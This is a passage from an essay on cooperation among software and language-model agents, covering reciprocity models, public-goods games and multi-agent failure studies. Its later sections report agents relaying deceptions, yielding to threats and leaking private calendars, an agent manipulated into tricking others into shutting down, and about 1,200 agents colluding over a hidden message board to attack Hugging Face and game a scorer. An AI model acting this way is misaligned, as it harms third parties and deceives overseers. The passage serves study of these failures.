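- *Unconditional cooperation*: query one site and wait as long as it takes.
- *Impatient cooperation*: query one site, and after a fixed wait withdraw the query and try another site.
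- *Conditional cooperation*: after each fixed wait, query a further site without withdrawing the earlier queries.
- *Grim cooperation*: query one site, and after a single fixed wait query all the others at once.
- *Defection*: query every site immediately.

The first four look the same from outside when the network is quiet. They differ visibly when the sites slow down, because conditional and grim agents then add to the load. An impatient agent never has more than one query outstanding, so it is a sensible default where sites allow withdrawals.

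### Whether an agent can take the load as given

Bicchieri and colleagues also argued that a self-interested designer would often choose to query a single site anyway. Suppose that *c* agents each query one site at random, *d* agents query every site, there are *s* sites, and each agent has *F* questions per second. Each site then receives *cF*/*s* + *dF* queries per second. The choice depends on how the average gap between queries compares with the time a site needs to answer one.

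If the gap between queries is much longer than the time a site takes to answer one, there are no queues, and both kinds of agent wait the same short time. If the gap is much shorter, the queues grow without limit, and both kinds wait forever. Querying everywhere helps only when the two times are about equal, because chance then makes some queues shorter than others and the greedy agent finds the shortest. This is very unlikely by the paper's calculation, which gives a probability of 1 in 2 million for an agent willing to wait a second and sites that answer in a thousandth of a second. So if queries cost anything, an agent should send only one.

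The load consists of the agents' own queries, but the argument treats it as unaffected by an agent's strategy. Suppose 100 agents share 10 sites, each agent has a question every two seconds, and each site takes 0.1 seconds to answer a query, so it can handle 10 per second. The times in the table come from the standard formula for a queue with random arrivals and a fixed service time.

| Agents that query every site | Queries per second at each site | Share of capacity | Average time to answer a single query |
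| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 5 | 50% | 0.15 seconds |
| 5 | 7.25 | 73% | 0.23 seconds |
| 10 | 9.5 | 95% | 1.05 seconds |
| 12 | 10.4 | 104% | Grows without limit |

Twelve greedy agents out of 100 overload a network that would otherwise run at half capacity. Grim agents are a greater danger because, if a brief slowdown pushed all 100 into querying every site, each site would receive 50 queries per second, five times what it can answer.

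Greedy use can also benefit an agent well before the sites are full. At half capacity, a single query spends an average of 0.05 seconds in a queue. An agent that queries all ten sites almost always finds one free, so it saves most of that time by sending nine extra queries. The saving is hardly worth it for a weather forecast, but it might be for a stock trade. As more agents query every site, the queues lengthen and the remaining agents have more to gain by doing the same. The argument for sending a single query holds only where the network has plenty of spare capacity or charges enough for users to notice.

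An owner with one agent can ignore its effect on the load, since a single greedy agent uses up only 5% of each site's capacity. But a designer with many customers has a selfish reason for restraint. If it supplied 12 of the 100 agents and made them greedy, its own customers would be stuck in the queues too.

The problem has continued since the early web. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that crawlers competing to download training data accidentally took some small code-hosting sites offline. It also describes a rate-limited service shared by many users' assistants. The assistants are anonymous to each other and can't negotiate. They make requests too often for users to approve each one, but users can control their assistant's general policy.

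### Keeping account of favours

Greedy help does little harm where the agents can pay. A's firm could buy the earlier slot from B at a price that leaves both better off. But an agent with nothing to offer today gets no help, even if it could offer a lot next week. Reciprocal help can work in this case because it depends on what the other agent has done or is likely to do in return.

The best-known form of reciprocity is tit-for-tat, a strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma that cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Robert Axelrod's simulations made the strategy famous in the 1980s. In *Reciprocity*, Sen (1996) argued that it suits few real exchanges of help. In Axelrod's game, both players act at once, and the stakes are the same in every round. In most real favours, one party does the work and the other benefits, and favours differ in size. If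 someone spends 5 minutes collecting your photographs and then asks for a lift to the airport that will take you 2 hours, you would agree under tit-for-tat, and you would keep agreeing to further lifts until you next needed something and were refused.

Sen proposed that an agent should keep a running balance with every other agent and help with a probability of

1 / (1 + exp((*x* − *βm* − *b*)/*τ*)),

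where exp is the exponential function. The terms are as follows:

- *x* is the extra cost to the helper of granting this request.
- *m* is the average cost of the helper's own tasks, which makes a favour count as large or small relative to its usual work.
- *b* is the helper's balance with the agent that is asking: everything that agent has saved it, minus everything it has spent on that agent.
- *β* sets how generous the helper is to strangers. With a balance of zero, it grants a favour that costs *βm* half the time.
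- *τ* sets how sharply the probability changes. When *τ* is close to zero, the agent nearly always grants requests below its limit and refuses those above it.

The probability that an agent helps rises with the balance and falls with the burden of helping. A stranger has some chance of getting help, so the agents avoid a deadlock in which each waits for another to do the first favour.

### B's two hours

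If B cleans A's table before doing its own job, B finishes that job two hours later and A finishes its analysis four hours earlier. Suppose B's jobs take four hours on average, and its designer uses Sen's settings of *β* = 0.5 and *τ* = 0.75, measuring everything in hours. B's limit for a stranger is then 0.5 × 4 = 2 hours, which equals the delay that helping A would cause.

| A's request | B's balance with A | Probability that B helps |
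| --- | --- | --- |
| Two-hour delay, no history | 0 | 50% |
| Two-hour delay, after A has saved B an hour | +1 | 79% |
| Two-hour delay, after one such favour that A hasn't returned | −2 | 6% |
| Five-minute favour, no history | 0 | 93% |
| Five-minute favour, after an unreturned two-hour one | −2 | 47% |

Unlike an agent playing tit-for-tat, B distinguishes small favours from large ones. It will probably make at most one sacrifice for A before requiring something in return, though it might still spend five minutes helping A in the meantime.

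A, by contrast, has saved four hours, so its balance with B is +4. If A uses the same formula and its own jobs take three hours on average, it will now grant a two-hour request from B with 99% probability. Helping A therefore raises A's willingness to help B by more than it lowers B's willingness to help A. If each such favour takes the helper two hours and saves the other agent four, B gains time on average as long as the chance that A ever returns the favour is above one half.

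That chance depends on A's design and on whether B will ever need something A can provide. Both agents must also measure costs in roughly the same way. Sen expected cooperation to break down if they disagreed widely about the cost of a favour. The choice of unit also matters, because *τ* is in the same unit as the costs. A designer who copied the value 0.75 but counted in minutes would get an agent that was nearly certain to help or nearly certain to refuse in almost every case.

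### Deliveries from a depot

Sen tested the formula on agents that deliver packets from a depot along four roads, to addresses one to three units away. A round trip costs an agent twice the distance, so the average delivery costs 4. An agent that is already going the same way can take a second packet for less. For example, carrying another agent's packet to the helper's own destination two units away costs the helper 2 and saves the other agent 4, the same ratio as in B's case. There were four types of agent:

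- *Philanthropic* agents accept every request.
- *Selfish* agents ask for help but never give it.
- *Individual* agents neither ask nor help.
- *Reciprocative* agents use the formula.

In groups of up to 100 agents with 500 deliveries each, philanthropic agents had costs about a third lower than individual agents. Reciprocative agents did almost as well, because they built up good balances and came to treat each other like philanthropists. Selfish agents that joined them did better than they would have alone but worse than the reciprocative agents, provided that the deliveries went on long enough. With few deliveries and a quarter of the group selfish, the selfish agents did better than the reciprocative agents, because each reciprocative agent gives a little help before it stops, and a selfish agent can get that help from all of them in turn.

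Tit-for-tat agents had lower average costs than reciprocative agents, by less than 5%, but shared the work far less evenly. Sen doubted that a group would be stable if some members did much more work than others.

These results depend on every favour taking less effort from the helper than it spares the other agent, a condition Sen built into the simulation. In *The Need for Greed in Artificial Decisionmakers*, Kremer-Herman and Gupta ran a simulation without that condition. They used Sugarscape, a model in which agents on a grid gather food, trade, reproduce and fight. Each agent weighted its own happiness by a selfishness factor *s* and everyone else's by 1 − *s*, and all 250 agents in a run started with the same factor. Over 100 runs at each setting, 67% of the completely selfless societies died out, as did 62% of the completely selfish ones. With *s* = 0.5, every society grew.

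The selfish agents killed and robbed each other, while the selfless ones sacrificed themselves for tiny gains to their neighbours, a mistake that Sen's philanthropists couldn't make. Kremer-Herman and Gupta conclude that societies need some greed and do well when they are 10% to 80% greedy. "Greed" is a strange word for much of this range, since an agent at 10% counts each neighbour nine times as heavily as itself. Kremer-Herman and Gupta also did not study selfish agents placed among generous ones, the situation that B's designer has to worry about.

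### Believing what others say

Reciprocative agents lose less to selfish ones if they warn each other. The danger is that selfish agents can send warnings too. In *Believing others*, Sen (2002) compared several versions of both types in groups of 100 with 500 deliveries each.

| How reciprocative agents decide | What selfish agents do | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Own balance, cautious (*β* = 0.5) | Never help | Reciprocative agents do better until about 80% of the group is selfish |
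| Own balance, generous (*β* = 2) | Never help | Selfish agents do better in every mixture |
| Everyone's reported balances | Never help | Selfish agents gain much less |
| Everyone's reported balances | Also slander agents that helped them | Reciprocative agents stop helping each other once liars pass about half the group |
| Everyone's reported balances | Slander helpers and praise each other | Liars win once they pass about 20% |
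| Reports from proven helpers only | Slander helpers and praise each other | Reciprocative agents do better |

The colluding liars did the most damage. At their most successful, they halved their own work, while the agents that believed them did about 75% more work than if they had never cooperated. Much of this happened because the simulation adds up reported balances. Each liar credits every other liar with 10 units, so in a group with 20 liars, each one receives 190 units of false credit. The honest agents would have to lose nearly a hundred two-unit favours to a liar before its total turned negative.

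The remedy was to count a report only if it came from an agent that had saved the listener more time than it had taken up. When half the group was selfish, the reciprocative agents then needed an average of 1,630 units of time and the liars 1,944. An agent working alone needed about 2,000, so the liars gained almost nothing from lying. Reciprocative agents using this version also overtook the selfish agents after about 100 deliveries per agent, compared with about 500 in the basic version without reports.

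The chance element in the formula mattered little. When Sen set *τ* to 0.04, which makes decisions almost deterministic, the reciprocative agents did slightly better, at 1,616 units. Cooperation seems to start because agents are willing to help a stranger when the effort is small enough, and a fixed limit on effort can provide that willingness without randomness.

Sen assumed that helpful agents are also honest, but admitted that this may be false. A helpful agent might slander others to keep a good partner to itself. The trust rule is also easy to exploit. An accomplice that once did B a five-minute favour has a positive balance, so B would accept its word in full, even if it credits a friend with ten hours of help. B could guard against this by capping the weight of each report at the amount of help the reporter has given B, so the accomplice's report would count for at most five minutes.

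### Strangers, new names and single meetings

Reciprocity works only when agents can recognise each other and will meet again, and open networks often satisfy neither condition. Bicchieri and colleagues noted that a greedy agent may go unnoticed in a large, anonymous group, since each agent observes only its own delays. Even an agent that identified the greedy one might never meet it again.

B has no balance to consult for a stranger, but one option is to judge the stranger by how other agents on the network have behaved. In *Analysis of Perceived Helpfulness in Adaptive Autonomous Agent Populations*, Frasheri, Cürüklü and Ekström had each agent record how often others had agreed to its requests, both overall and for each agent separately. Each agent combined the two figures to decide how willing to be to help. Given enough interactions, helpful agents could limit how much unhelpful ones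 exploited them. The overall figure gives B a reasonable first guess about a newcomer, but it is somewhat unfair to a helpful newcomer on an unhelpful network, who is judged by the conduct of others. Two helpful agents may then never learn that the other is helpful.

New identities are harder to deal with. After one unreturned favour, A has a 6% chance of getting a second, but if A can come back under another name, the chance returns to 50%. Since B's help saves A four hours, the new name is worth about 1.7 hours to A, and A gains by switching if getting the name takes less effort than that. A network can make names harder to get or tie them to a verified owner, as covered in the discussion of enforcement. Otherwise B has to be less generous to everyone it doesn't know. If B lowers *β* to 0.1 for newcomers, it grants a stranger's two-hour request only 11% of the time but still grants a five-minute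 one 60% of the time. Newcomers can then build up credit with small exchanges, though even honest ones have to wait before anyone does them a large favour.

Sen concedes that selfishness is the logical choice for agents that meet only once. Selfish agents also did better, even with the trust rule, once the group had grown to 500 and each agent still had only 500 deliveries, because they had more strangers to exploit.

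However, agents may meet less often than their principals do. A's firm might start a new agent every morning and delete it in the evening, but still share the store with B's firm for years. B should then keep its balance with A's firm. Bicchieri and colleagues suggest something similar with "neighbourhoods" of agents, such as the agents of people who work in one office. These agents seldom query the same distant site at the same moment, but their queries often pass through the same servers, so they affect each other repeatedly. Bicchieri and colleagues hypothesise that cooperation could start in such groups and spread. Their supporting result, that a few conditional cooperators can make cooperation stable, assumes a fixed population.

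Tag-based cooperation needs no memory. A tag is a visible marker, such as a team name or a version label, and an agent helps others whose tags resemble its own. In evolutionary models, successful agents leave more copies, which inherit the tag and the habit of helping, so a group of mutual helpers with the same tag grows. Eventually a free rider with that tag appears, does better than the helpers and multiplies, until the group has too few helpers and declines. Meanwhile, another group of helpers has formed around a different tag, so cooperation can survive in the population even though each group is temporary.

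Tags would help A, B and C less than this suggests. A program can copy a tag instantly, probably faster than helpers can form a group around a new one. If the tag identifies an agent's firm, B will help its own firm's agents and refuse A, even though A needs the table. A tag would be more useful if it reliably marked agents that return favours, but someone would then have to check which agents were entitled to carry it.

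For a single meeting between strangers, greedy help may be the better arrangement. If A pays for the earlier slot when B delivers the table, neither agent needs to know the other's history or expect to meet again.

### Language models in commons and public-goods games

Sen wrote the rules his agents followed, whereas agents built on language models have habits learned in training. Researchers have begun to measure these habits in group versions of the prisoner's dilemma. These include public-goods games, in which players contribute to a pool that benefits everyone, and commons games, in which players take from a stock that regrows if enough of it is left.

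Willis and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini write strategies for such games in plain language and then turn them into code. Half the instructions asked for a collective attitude and half for a selfish one, and the models produced 9,216 strategies. Because the strategies are ordinary programs, the researchers could run groups of up to 256 agents, and a developer could inspect a strategy before using it.

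In their public-goods game, each player either keeps one unit or contributes it. The game doubles the contributions and divides them equally among all players. If everyone contributes, each player gets 2 units, and if nobody does, each keeps 1. A contributor gets back half of its unit in a group of 4, but about 0.03 of it in a group of 64, so greed becomes more tempting as the group grows. In the commons game, if everyone shows restraint, each agent gets 2 units per round, or 40 over 20 rounds. If everyone takes the maximum in the first round, each gets 4 units, the stock is gone and nobody gets anything more.

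The models differed substantially in how well their strategies did together. Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and attitude of users with higher payoffs. In the larger groups, selfish strategies came to dominate and total payoffs fell. The agents were anonymous and couldn't communicate, so they had no way to build reputations. The researchers describe where imitation leads but don't predict how quickly any real network would get there.

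Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, found that models cooperated to the point of waste. Six players each had 40 units and could contribute 0, 2 or 4 to a pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool fell short of 120, a catastrophe would wipe out everyone's remaining units with a probability the researchers varied. Contributing an equal share of 20 units each makes sense for the group when the risk is above 50%. At a risk of 10%, players who contribute nothing can expect to keep 36 units, compared with 20 for players who contribute their share.

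Huynh and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.20, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. When each model played with copies of itself, four of the five contributed roughly an equal share at every level of risk above zero. Four of the five also contributed when there was no risk. Benevolence can't explain this, because the pool returns nothing to anyone. Several models correctly identified the choice with the higher expected payoff but kept contributing the same amount.

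The task's wording probably explains part of the pattern. The basic prompt called the pool a "climate account", said that the group "must" reach the target and hinted twice at an equal split. At zero risk, neutral wording made no difference, but most models contributed less when told that only their own payoff mattered. Even with that instruction, only GPT-5.6 Luna switched from contributing little at low risk to contributing its share at high risk.

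Partners had surprisingly little influence on how much the models contributed. When Huynh and colleagues surrounded a model with five scripted players who never contributed, the target was out of reach and every contribution was a loss. A reciprocative agent would have stopped contributing, but no model settled on contributing nothing. Exact fair shares also left no room for error in mixed groups. Six players who each contribute 2 units per round have 108 units after nine rounds. If one contributes nothing in the last round, the pool ends at 118 and misses the target. At a risk of 90%, the other five can then expect 2 units each instead of 20, and the sixth can expect 2.2.

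Huynh and colleagues also simulated players imitating those with higher payoffs, always in groups of six. When one group was the whole population, the model that contributed least spread, and the group failed more often. In a population of 30, the model that contributed exactly its fair share did best at moderate and high risk. Within any group, the player who contributes least earns most, but when imitators can also see other groups, a fair player in a successful group can earn more than a greedy player in a failed one. This is compatible with the result about larger groups, because Huynh and colleagues enlarged only the population, while Willis and colleagues enlarged the groups themselves, which makes each player's contribution count for less.

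All these models are small or run without extended reasoning. Huynh and colleagues chose theirs because firms might plausibly deploy such models in large numbers, and they cite earlier work that found reasoning models took the benefits of a public good without contributing. The 2026 paper *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* covers 38 games, including public-goods and commons games, and reports differences between providers and between generations of models. A designer therefore can't assume that a new version of a model will share as the old one did.

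Agents can also use a shared resource greedily without being instructed to. In *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), four agents shared a renewable energy reserve. Each aimed to keep its own electricity service running, and none was instructed to protect the reserve. They overused it, which also defeated their own goal, since each would need the reserve later. Telling an agent to pursue its long-term self-interest may not prevent overuse if the agent doesn't work out how its withdrawals will affect the supply.

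An obvious remedy is to let the agents make their own rules. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) describes an attempt in which five agents shared a fishery. In each round they chose their catches, discussed possible rules, wrote the rules as short programs and voted on them. In the harshest version, the fish could not support all five. The agents readily drafted laws that would have saved the group by removing members, but almost never passed them. Greed alone may not explain those votes, since kindness could equally lead an agent to refuse to expel a colleague. The more common problem is overuse that everyone could survive by cutting back, which is what A, B and C would face with a crowded store. In that case, voters would give up much less by passing a rule that limits each agent's share.

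## Help that fails, oversteps or harms

An agent willing to help, whether for a fee, a favour or nothing, can still leave the other agent worse off. If agent B agrees to clean agent A's table, B may do more than A wanted or use its own method instead of A's. The two may also never agree on what B should do, even though both are trying to.

### How far help departs from a request

In *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy*, Falcone and Castelfranchi (1999) compare what one agent delegates with what the other takes on. They treat a task as an action and its intended result, so a helper can keep to both, add to them or change them. In the table, A has asked B to run a particular script so that no duplicate rows remain.

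| Level | What the helper does | What B does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Literal help | Exactly the delegated task | Runs the script and returns the table |
| Overhelp | More than the task, without changing the client's plan | Runs the script and also corrects the postcodes |
| Critical help | Achieves the result by a different action | Sees that the script misses duplicates with different date formats, and uses a better tool |
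| Critical overhelp | Changes the action and also does more | Uses the better tool and also corrects the postcodes |
| Hyper-critical help | Serves an interest the client overlooked, without fully achieving the delegated result | Sees that many "duplicates" are separate deliveries to one address, and leaves them in |

A helper needs some of this freedom because the client rarely knows everything relevant. For example, A can't tell which tool suits the table until someone has looked through the table. Falcone and Castelfranchi therefore think that clients often have to specify only a result and leave the method open. But an agent that can plan for itself is more likely to deliver something the client didn't expect.

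The levels measure how far help departs from the request, not how good it is, so hyper-critical help could improve A's report or ruin it. If A's scanner records every parcel twice, the rows are duplicates, and leaving them in doubles the totals. Falcone and Castelfranchi class disagreement over such a case as a disagreement about what an action will achieve. They also describe conflicts from poor coordination, as when A has already arranged for C to correct the postcodes and B's corrections clash with C's. B may also be right about the rows but lack the authority to decide what counts as a delivery in another firm's report.

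In their account, a helper can either propose a change or just make it. This choice probably matters more than the level of help when the agents have different owners. B can put corrected postcodes in a new column without asking, because A can ignore them. But B should ask before leaving the duplicates in, because that changes the result A is relying on.

### Help at someone else's expense

Falcone and Castelfranchi set aside the helper's own goals, so every helper in their scheme means well. An agent working for another principal may not mean well, and it can do harm at any of the five levels of help.

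For example, B might give A literal help by cleaning its table on time and exactly as asked, but keep a copy of the customers' addresses for its own firm. A's firm has then lost its customer list to a competitor. This is worse than the greedy help described earlier, because an agent that asks for a fee tells A the price, and A can refuse.

Two agents can also help each other at the expense of a third. Suppose A, B and C all need the store's largest file, but A and B always pass the lock directly to each other when they finish, so C never gets a turn. Each handover is a favour, and by Sen's method of keeping accounts, A and B would have an excellent relationship.

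Collusion is unauthorised cooperation, usually hidden, that harms someone outside it. The handovers are collusion if the store's rules require agents to release a lock to whoever has waited longest. The bidders mentioned earlier who agreed to push up a price, and the sellers who fixed a minimum, were also colluding.

### Honest agents that can't arrange a meeting

Benevolent agents can also fail when they attempt only literal help. In the meeting-scheduling experiments by Chugh and colleagues, the agents only had to find free half-hours. In one scenario, one, three, five or seven students each wanted a private meeting with Professor Alvarez, who had also set aside time for grant writing and paper revisions. In the other, the professor had to arrange a single meeting with the same numbers of teaching assistants, whose courses left few times when everyone was free.

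Each person had an agent running on OpenClaw, open-source software that gives a language model memory, tools and messaging channels. In the all-GPT configuration, every agent used GPT-5.4. In the mixed configuration, one agent, usually the professor's, used Claude Opus 4.8. The agents' instructions covered their goals, calendars and messaging tools, but not how to conduct a conversation. A single agent with all the calendars could have solved either scenario. Chugh and colleagues ran each combination ten times and counted a run as a success only if all the agents agreed on the times and kept their existing appointments.

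In the first experiment (E1), the agents exchanged private messages, and each kept a separate context, or working memory, for each correspondent. When students wanted private meetings, the professor's agent usually gave out slots in the order students asked and turned later students away instead of rearranging earlier bookings. With five students, both configurations succeeded 60% of the time. In the all-GPT configuration, even with only one student, the two agents exchanged about 160 messages on average because they kept thanking and acknowledging each other after booking the meeting.

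The group meeting went worse, and the mixed configuration failed every time there was more than one assistant. The Opus agent tended to ask everyone for their availability, but when it wrote to one assistant it couldn't see the others' replies. Some groups kept talking without agreeing, and in others the assistants booked different times. The GPT agent tended to propose a time first, which worked if everyone was free then.

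E2 gave each agent one context for all its conversations. With seven assistants, the success rate of the mixed configuration rose from 0% to 90%, because the professor's agent could now combine the replies. Sharing context helped less with the private meetings, where the professor's agent still failed to fit everyone in. Some students' agents altered existing appointments after mistaking them for the new one. The Opus agent also sent students updates about meetings that didn't involve them, which disclosed other people's business and prompted another round of thank-you messages.

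E3 put everyone arranging the group meeting in one channel, where all the agents received messages in the same order. Compared with E2, this cut the number of messages by a factor of 3 to 10 in the mixed configuration and 20 to 25 in the all-GPT one. The table gives the results for a meeting with five assistants.

| Experiment | Success, all-GPT | Success, mixed | Average messages, all-GPT | Average messages, mixed |
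| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| E1: private messages, separate contexts | 30% | 0% | 242 | 126 |
| E2: private messages, shared context | 50% | 90% | 237 | 204 |
| E3: group channel | 60% | 80% | 10 | 46 |

The channel delivers messages in order but doesn't control when agents write them. Suppose Alice's agent has proposed Tuesday, Cara's has asked for Wednesday, and Bob's has agreed to Wednesday. Alice's agent starts writing a message that moves everyone to Wednesday. Before it finishes, Cara's agent gives way and accepts Tuesday. The group still has no meeting time, although each agent is trying to accommodate the others.

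Ten runs leave wide margins of error, and Chugh and colleagues give no confidence intervals. By the standard exact calculation at 95% confidence, nine successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate from 56% to almost 100%, and zero successes in ten are compatible with a rate of up to 31%. These ranges don't overlap, so the rise from 0% to 90% is very unlikely to be chance. The difference between 90% and 80% could easily be chance, so there is little evidence that the group channel made the mixed configuration less reliable. The fall in all-GPT messages is much more certain, because the counts varied little from run to run.

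The agents probably struggled with the conversation rather than with reading a calendar. *The Inbox as a Coordination Primitive for LLM Agent Societies* (2026), which used a different scheduling set-up, reports that a model's replies about its calendar matched the exact answer in 95.4% to 99.9% of cases, depending on the form of the reply. Similarly, A and B might each understand the deliveries table perfectly and still need a rule about who writes next and when the exchange ends.

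### What one faulty agent can do

The other three experiments each introduced a faulty or malicious participant. In E4, one agent in the group scenario answered promptly but always gave an excuse for why its principal couldn't attend. This often delayed the meeting beyond the requested week, because the task didn't specify how many people had to attend or who could postpone it. In the all-GPT configuration, the professor's agent often booked a time with the available assistants, then cancelled it when the faulty agent objected. In the mixed configuration, it often booked nothing while it waited for the professor to decide. In the successful runs, it booked the meeting first and let the professor decide whether to postpone it.

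E5 tested pressure and deception. In the pressure test, a student's agent threatened to report the professor to the department for discrimination unless the professor cancelled a commitment and accepted a particular time. In some runs, the agent made a softer request for accommodation instead. Both tactics sometimes worked. In the all-GPT runs, the professor's agent moved the commitment or booked over it, while the Opus agent shortened the professor's attendance.

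In the deception test, one agent falsely told another that an existing commitment had been cancelled. The models refused direct requests to lie, but a dishonest principal could present the false claim to its agent as fact, and the agent passed it on. Students' agents and the professor's agent deceived each other. Some agents changed the calendar even after recognising that the claim was unverified.

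Deception succeeded in every all-GPT run and in 20% to 30% of the mixed runs. This is poor evidence that Opus is harder to deceive, because Chugh and colleagues refined their deceptive prompts on the all-GPT configuration and reused them on the mixed one. They expect further refinement could raise the success rate in the mixed runs.

The same trick could work on B. If A reports that C's process has died, A may be lying, or A's firm may have told it something false. B can't tell which from the message, but it doesn't need to, because it can check the store to see whether the process is still running. If the store has no information on this, B can leave the lock alone.

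E6 used requests that seemed harmless. In one test, a student asked a mutual acquaintance to host a gathering and invite a particular person without revealing the student's involvement. With GPT-5.4, the acquaintance's agent complied and the target accepted the invitation. With Opus, the acquaintance's agent revealed it to the target. These attempts succeeded less often than the other attacks, partly because the student's own agent often refused to send the request, but even one success could give a stalker access to someone.

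In the other test, several students' agents each asked for the professor's availability on one weekday, and an adversary combined the answers. The professor's agent revealed free times and event names in every run of both configurations. Some attempts to reconstruct the whole week failed, but only because the agents made mistakes reporting, relaying or recording the answers.

Agents can collude in this way without sending a suspicious message. Even the students' agents might have had no information about the plan, since each had only a routine question to ask. In the data store, five agents could each ask B how busy it will be on a different day, then combine the answers to work out its firm's production schedule. B could guard against this by answering "not before Thursday" instead of listing its jobs. Detecting the plan would take an observer who could see several conversations, and such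 detection is one purpose of the five-layer architecture that Chugh and colleagues propose.

### Agents that teach, warn and mislead each other

Unlike the scheduling agents, which had narrow roles, the six OpenClaw agents in *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) had email accounts, their own files, the ability to run commands and access to the chat service Discord. Twenty researchers tried to break them over two weeks in February 2026. Two agents, Doug and Mira, used Claude Opus 4.6 and had the same owner. The other four used Kimi K2.5. Shapira and colleagues describe individual cases and do not estimate how often agents fail. They also let untrusted people message the agents, against OpenClaw's advice, so the cases are evidence of what can happen under loose supervision.

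In one case that went well, a researcher prompted Doug to teach Mira how to download research papers. Doug's first instructions failed because Mira's machine had no browser and the website blocked its requests. Mira reported exactly what had gone wrong, Doug suggested another address, and the download worked.

Doug later warned Mira, unprompted, about a researcher named Natalie, who had asked each of them to move a file. Doug had refused and Mira had complied. When their owner reminded them to deal with their email, both posted summaries of their recent work in a shared channel. Doug noticed that Natalie had made the same requests to both and told Mira that Natalie was probing their file systems. Mira asked their owner for guidance and announced that it would stop complying with such requests.

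Doug's warning is a good example of unrequested help. But Shapira and colleagues found no lasting record of the new policy in Mira's memory files, so Mira might have complied again the following week. They also question whether one agent should change another's policy without the owner's approval. Doug and Mira had the same owner, who could read their exchange. A warning from A to B would cross between firms, and B would have to consider whether A gained anything by making C look dangerous.

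Agreement between agents can also give them false confidence. In another case, a researcher emailed Doug and Mira claiming to be their real owner and saying an impostor had taken over the owner's Discord account. Both agents rightly rejected the email and congratulated each other. But they had both made the mistake of checking the claim with the owner's Discord account, which an impostor would have controlled, so their agreement added no assurance.

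Ash, one of the Kimi agents, had agreed to keep a secret for Natalie, who was not its owner. When she asked it to delete the email containing the secret, it had no tool for that, so with her approval it wiped its own email set-up. This didn't help, because the email was still in the mailbox on the provider's server, and Ash's owner had to reinstall the software. An outside agent then put Ash on an "arrests" list for stealing credentials. This warning was false, since Natalie had requested the deletion herself, but there is no sign that the agent that issued it was lying.

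In a more serious case, a researcher persuaded Ash to write a "constitution" for the Discord server with him and to keep a link to it in its memory. He could still edit the document, and he added special days with their own rules, including one on which Ash was supposed to trick other agents into shutting down. Ash refused about half the time, but eventually complied in every case after the researcher reworded the instructions. It sent manipulative emails to another agent, removed researchers from the server, and, without being asked, shared the constitution with a third agent. Sharing rules is normally cooperative, but here it gave the researcher a way to influence that agent too.

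Natalie later impersonated Ash's owner and told Ash that a named person was planning violence. Ash emailed the accusation to its contacts and tried to post it on Moltbook, a social network for agents. A sincere warning about a real threat would have looked the same to the recipients.

Even harmless cooperation can waste an owner's money. When a researcher told Ash and another agent, Flux, to respond to each other's messages with a comment and a question, they continued for about an hour and designed a protocol for coordinating agents, a goal they had set themselves.

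### Twelve hundred agents on a message board

In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, agents cooperated on a far larger scale, and the cooperation itself broke their designer's rules. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated independently with a researcher from Redwood Research and published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

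OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skills, and each agent was supposed to work in isolation. The test's makers estimated that 30% to 40% of its targets were impossible to break in the required way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some found they could leave each other messages through a shared software repository. One of them started the main message board on 8 July. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used it to send more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack.

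According to METR, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could get it to mark their impossible tasks as passed. They expected the scorer to check their records for cheating, but as far as METR could establish, OpenAI wasn't running that check.

The agents developed their own norms. To manage shared tools and avoid interfering with each other, they marked who owned a piece of work and used signals such as HOLD, VETO and STOP. They set up personal mailboxes, and began signing messages after some agents impersonated others. A few traded favours, with one agent offering to run a process for another in return for the same service. The norms sometimes failed to prevent conflict, but A, B and C would need much the same methods. A HOLD signal prevents interference equally well whether the agents' task is harmless, such as preparing a delivery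 report, or harmful, such as breaking into a company.

Some agents also ran experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks, to get information for the rest. Others acted as recruiters, looking for agents with little of their budget left and sometimes pressing them hard. The agents that volunteered for these experiments went beyond benevolence as Mohamed and Huhns define it, since a benevolent agent doesn't give up its own goal. They did meet the condition that help should be intended to benefit the helper's society. That condition's weakness is that the society can be a message board that doesn't include Hugging Face.

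METR found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their assigned work. They joined because they expected the group's research to be useful and were generally inclined to help their "peers". One researcher noted that the agents' training had included collaboration in some cases, which might explain this, but METR had no mandate to investigate it.

OpenAI set the dates that the investigation covered and could remove non-public information, although METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the report notes it. Because the roughly 1,300 transcripts were very long, the investigators relied on AI agents to read most of them. Those agents used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models METR identified in the attack, and METR can't rule out that the agents' analysis was misleading. The counts of agents and messages are probably more reliable than the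 explanations of motive.

All the agents had one principal, OpenAI, and about 95% were copies of the same unreleased research model. METR suggests this similarity may explain how they understood each other's very terse messages. Agents from different firms might be slower to treat one another as peers, so the incident is weak evidence about how often they would do the same.

### Cooperation and right conduct

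An agent can cooperate well with other agents and still act wrongly. The Hugging Face attackers shared their work and took risks for each other while deceiving their own developer and harming another company. An agent can also act rightly by refusing to cooperate, as Doug did when Natalie asked it to move a file. The acquaintance's agent broke the confidence of the agent that had asked for its help by exposing the student behind the invitation, and this made the target safer.

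Norms such as answering promptly and returning favours govern how agents treat each other in a joint project, but not whether the project should go ahead. Before agent B helps agent A, it also has to consider whether its own firm permits the help and how the help would affect a third party, C. B can't rely on A's assurances alone on either question, because A may be mistaken or have an interest in the answer.

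B can't refuse to help A every time another agent would lose by it. If A pays for B's next free slot, C has to wait longer, but agents on a shared store can expect such competition, and C has no complaint if it had the same chance to pay. C does have a complaint if B deletes a lock that C's process is still using, or if A gets the slot by falsely reporting that C has withdrawn, because C then loses through damage to its work or through deception.

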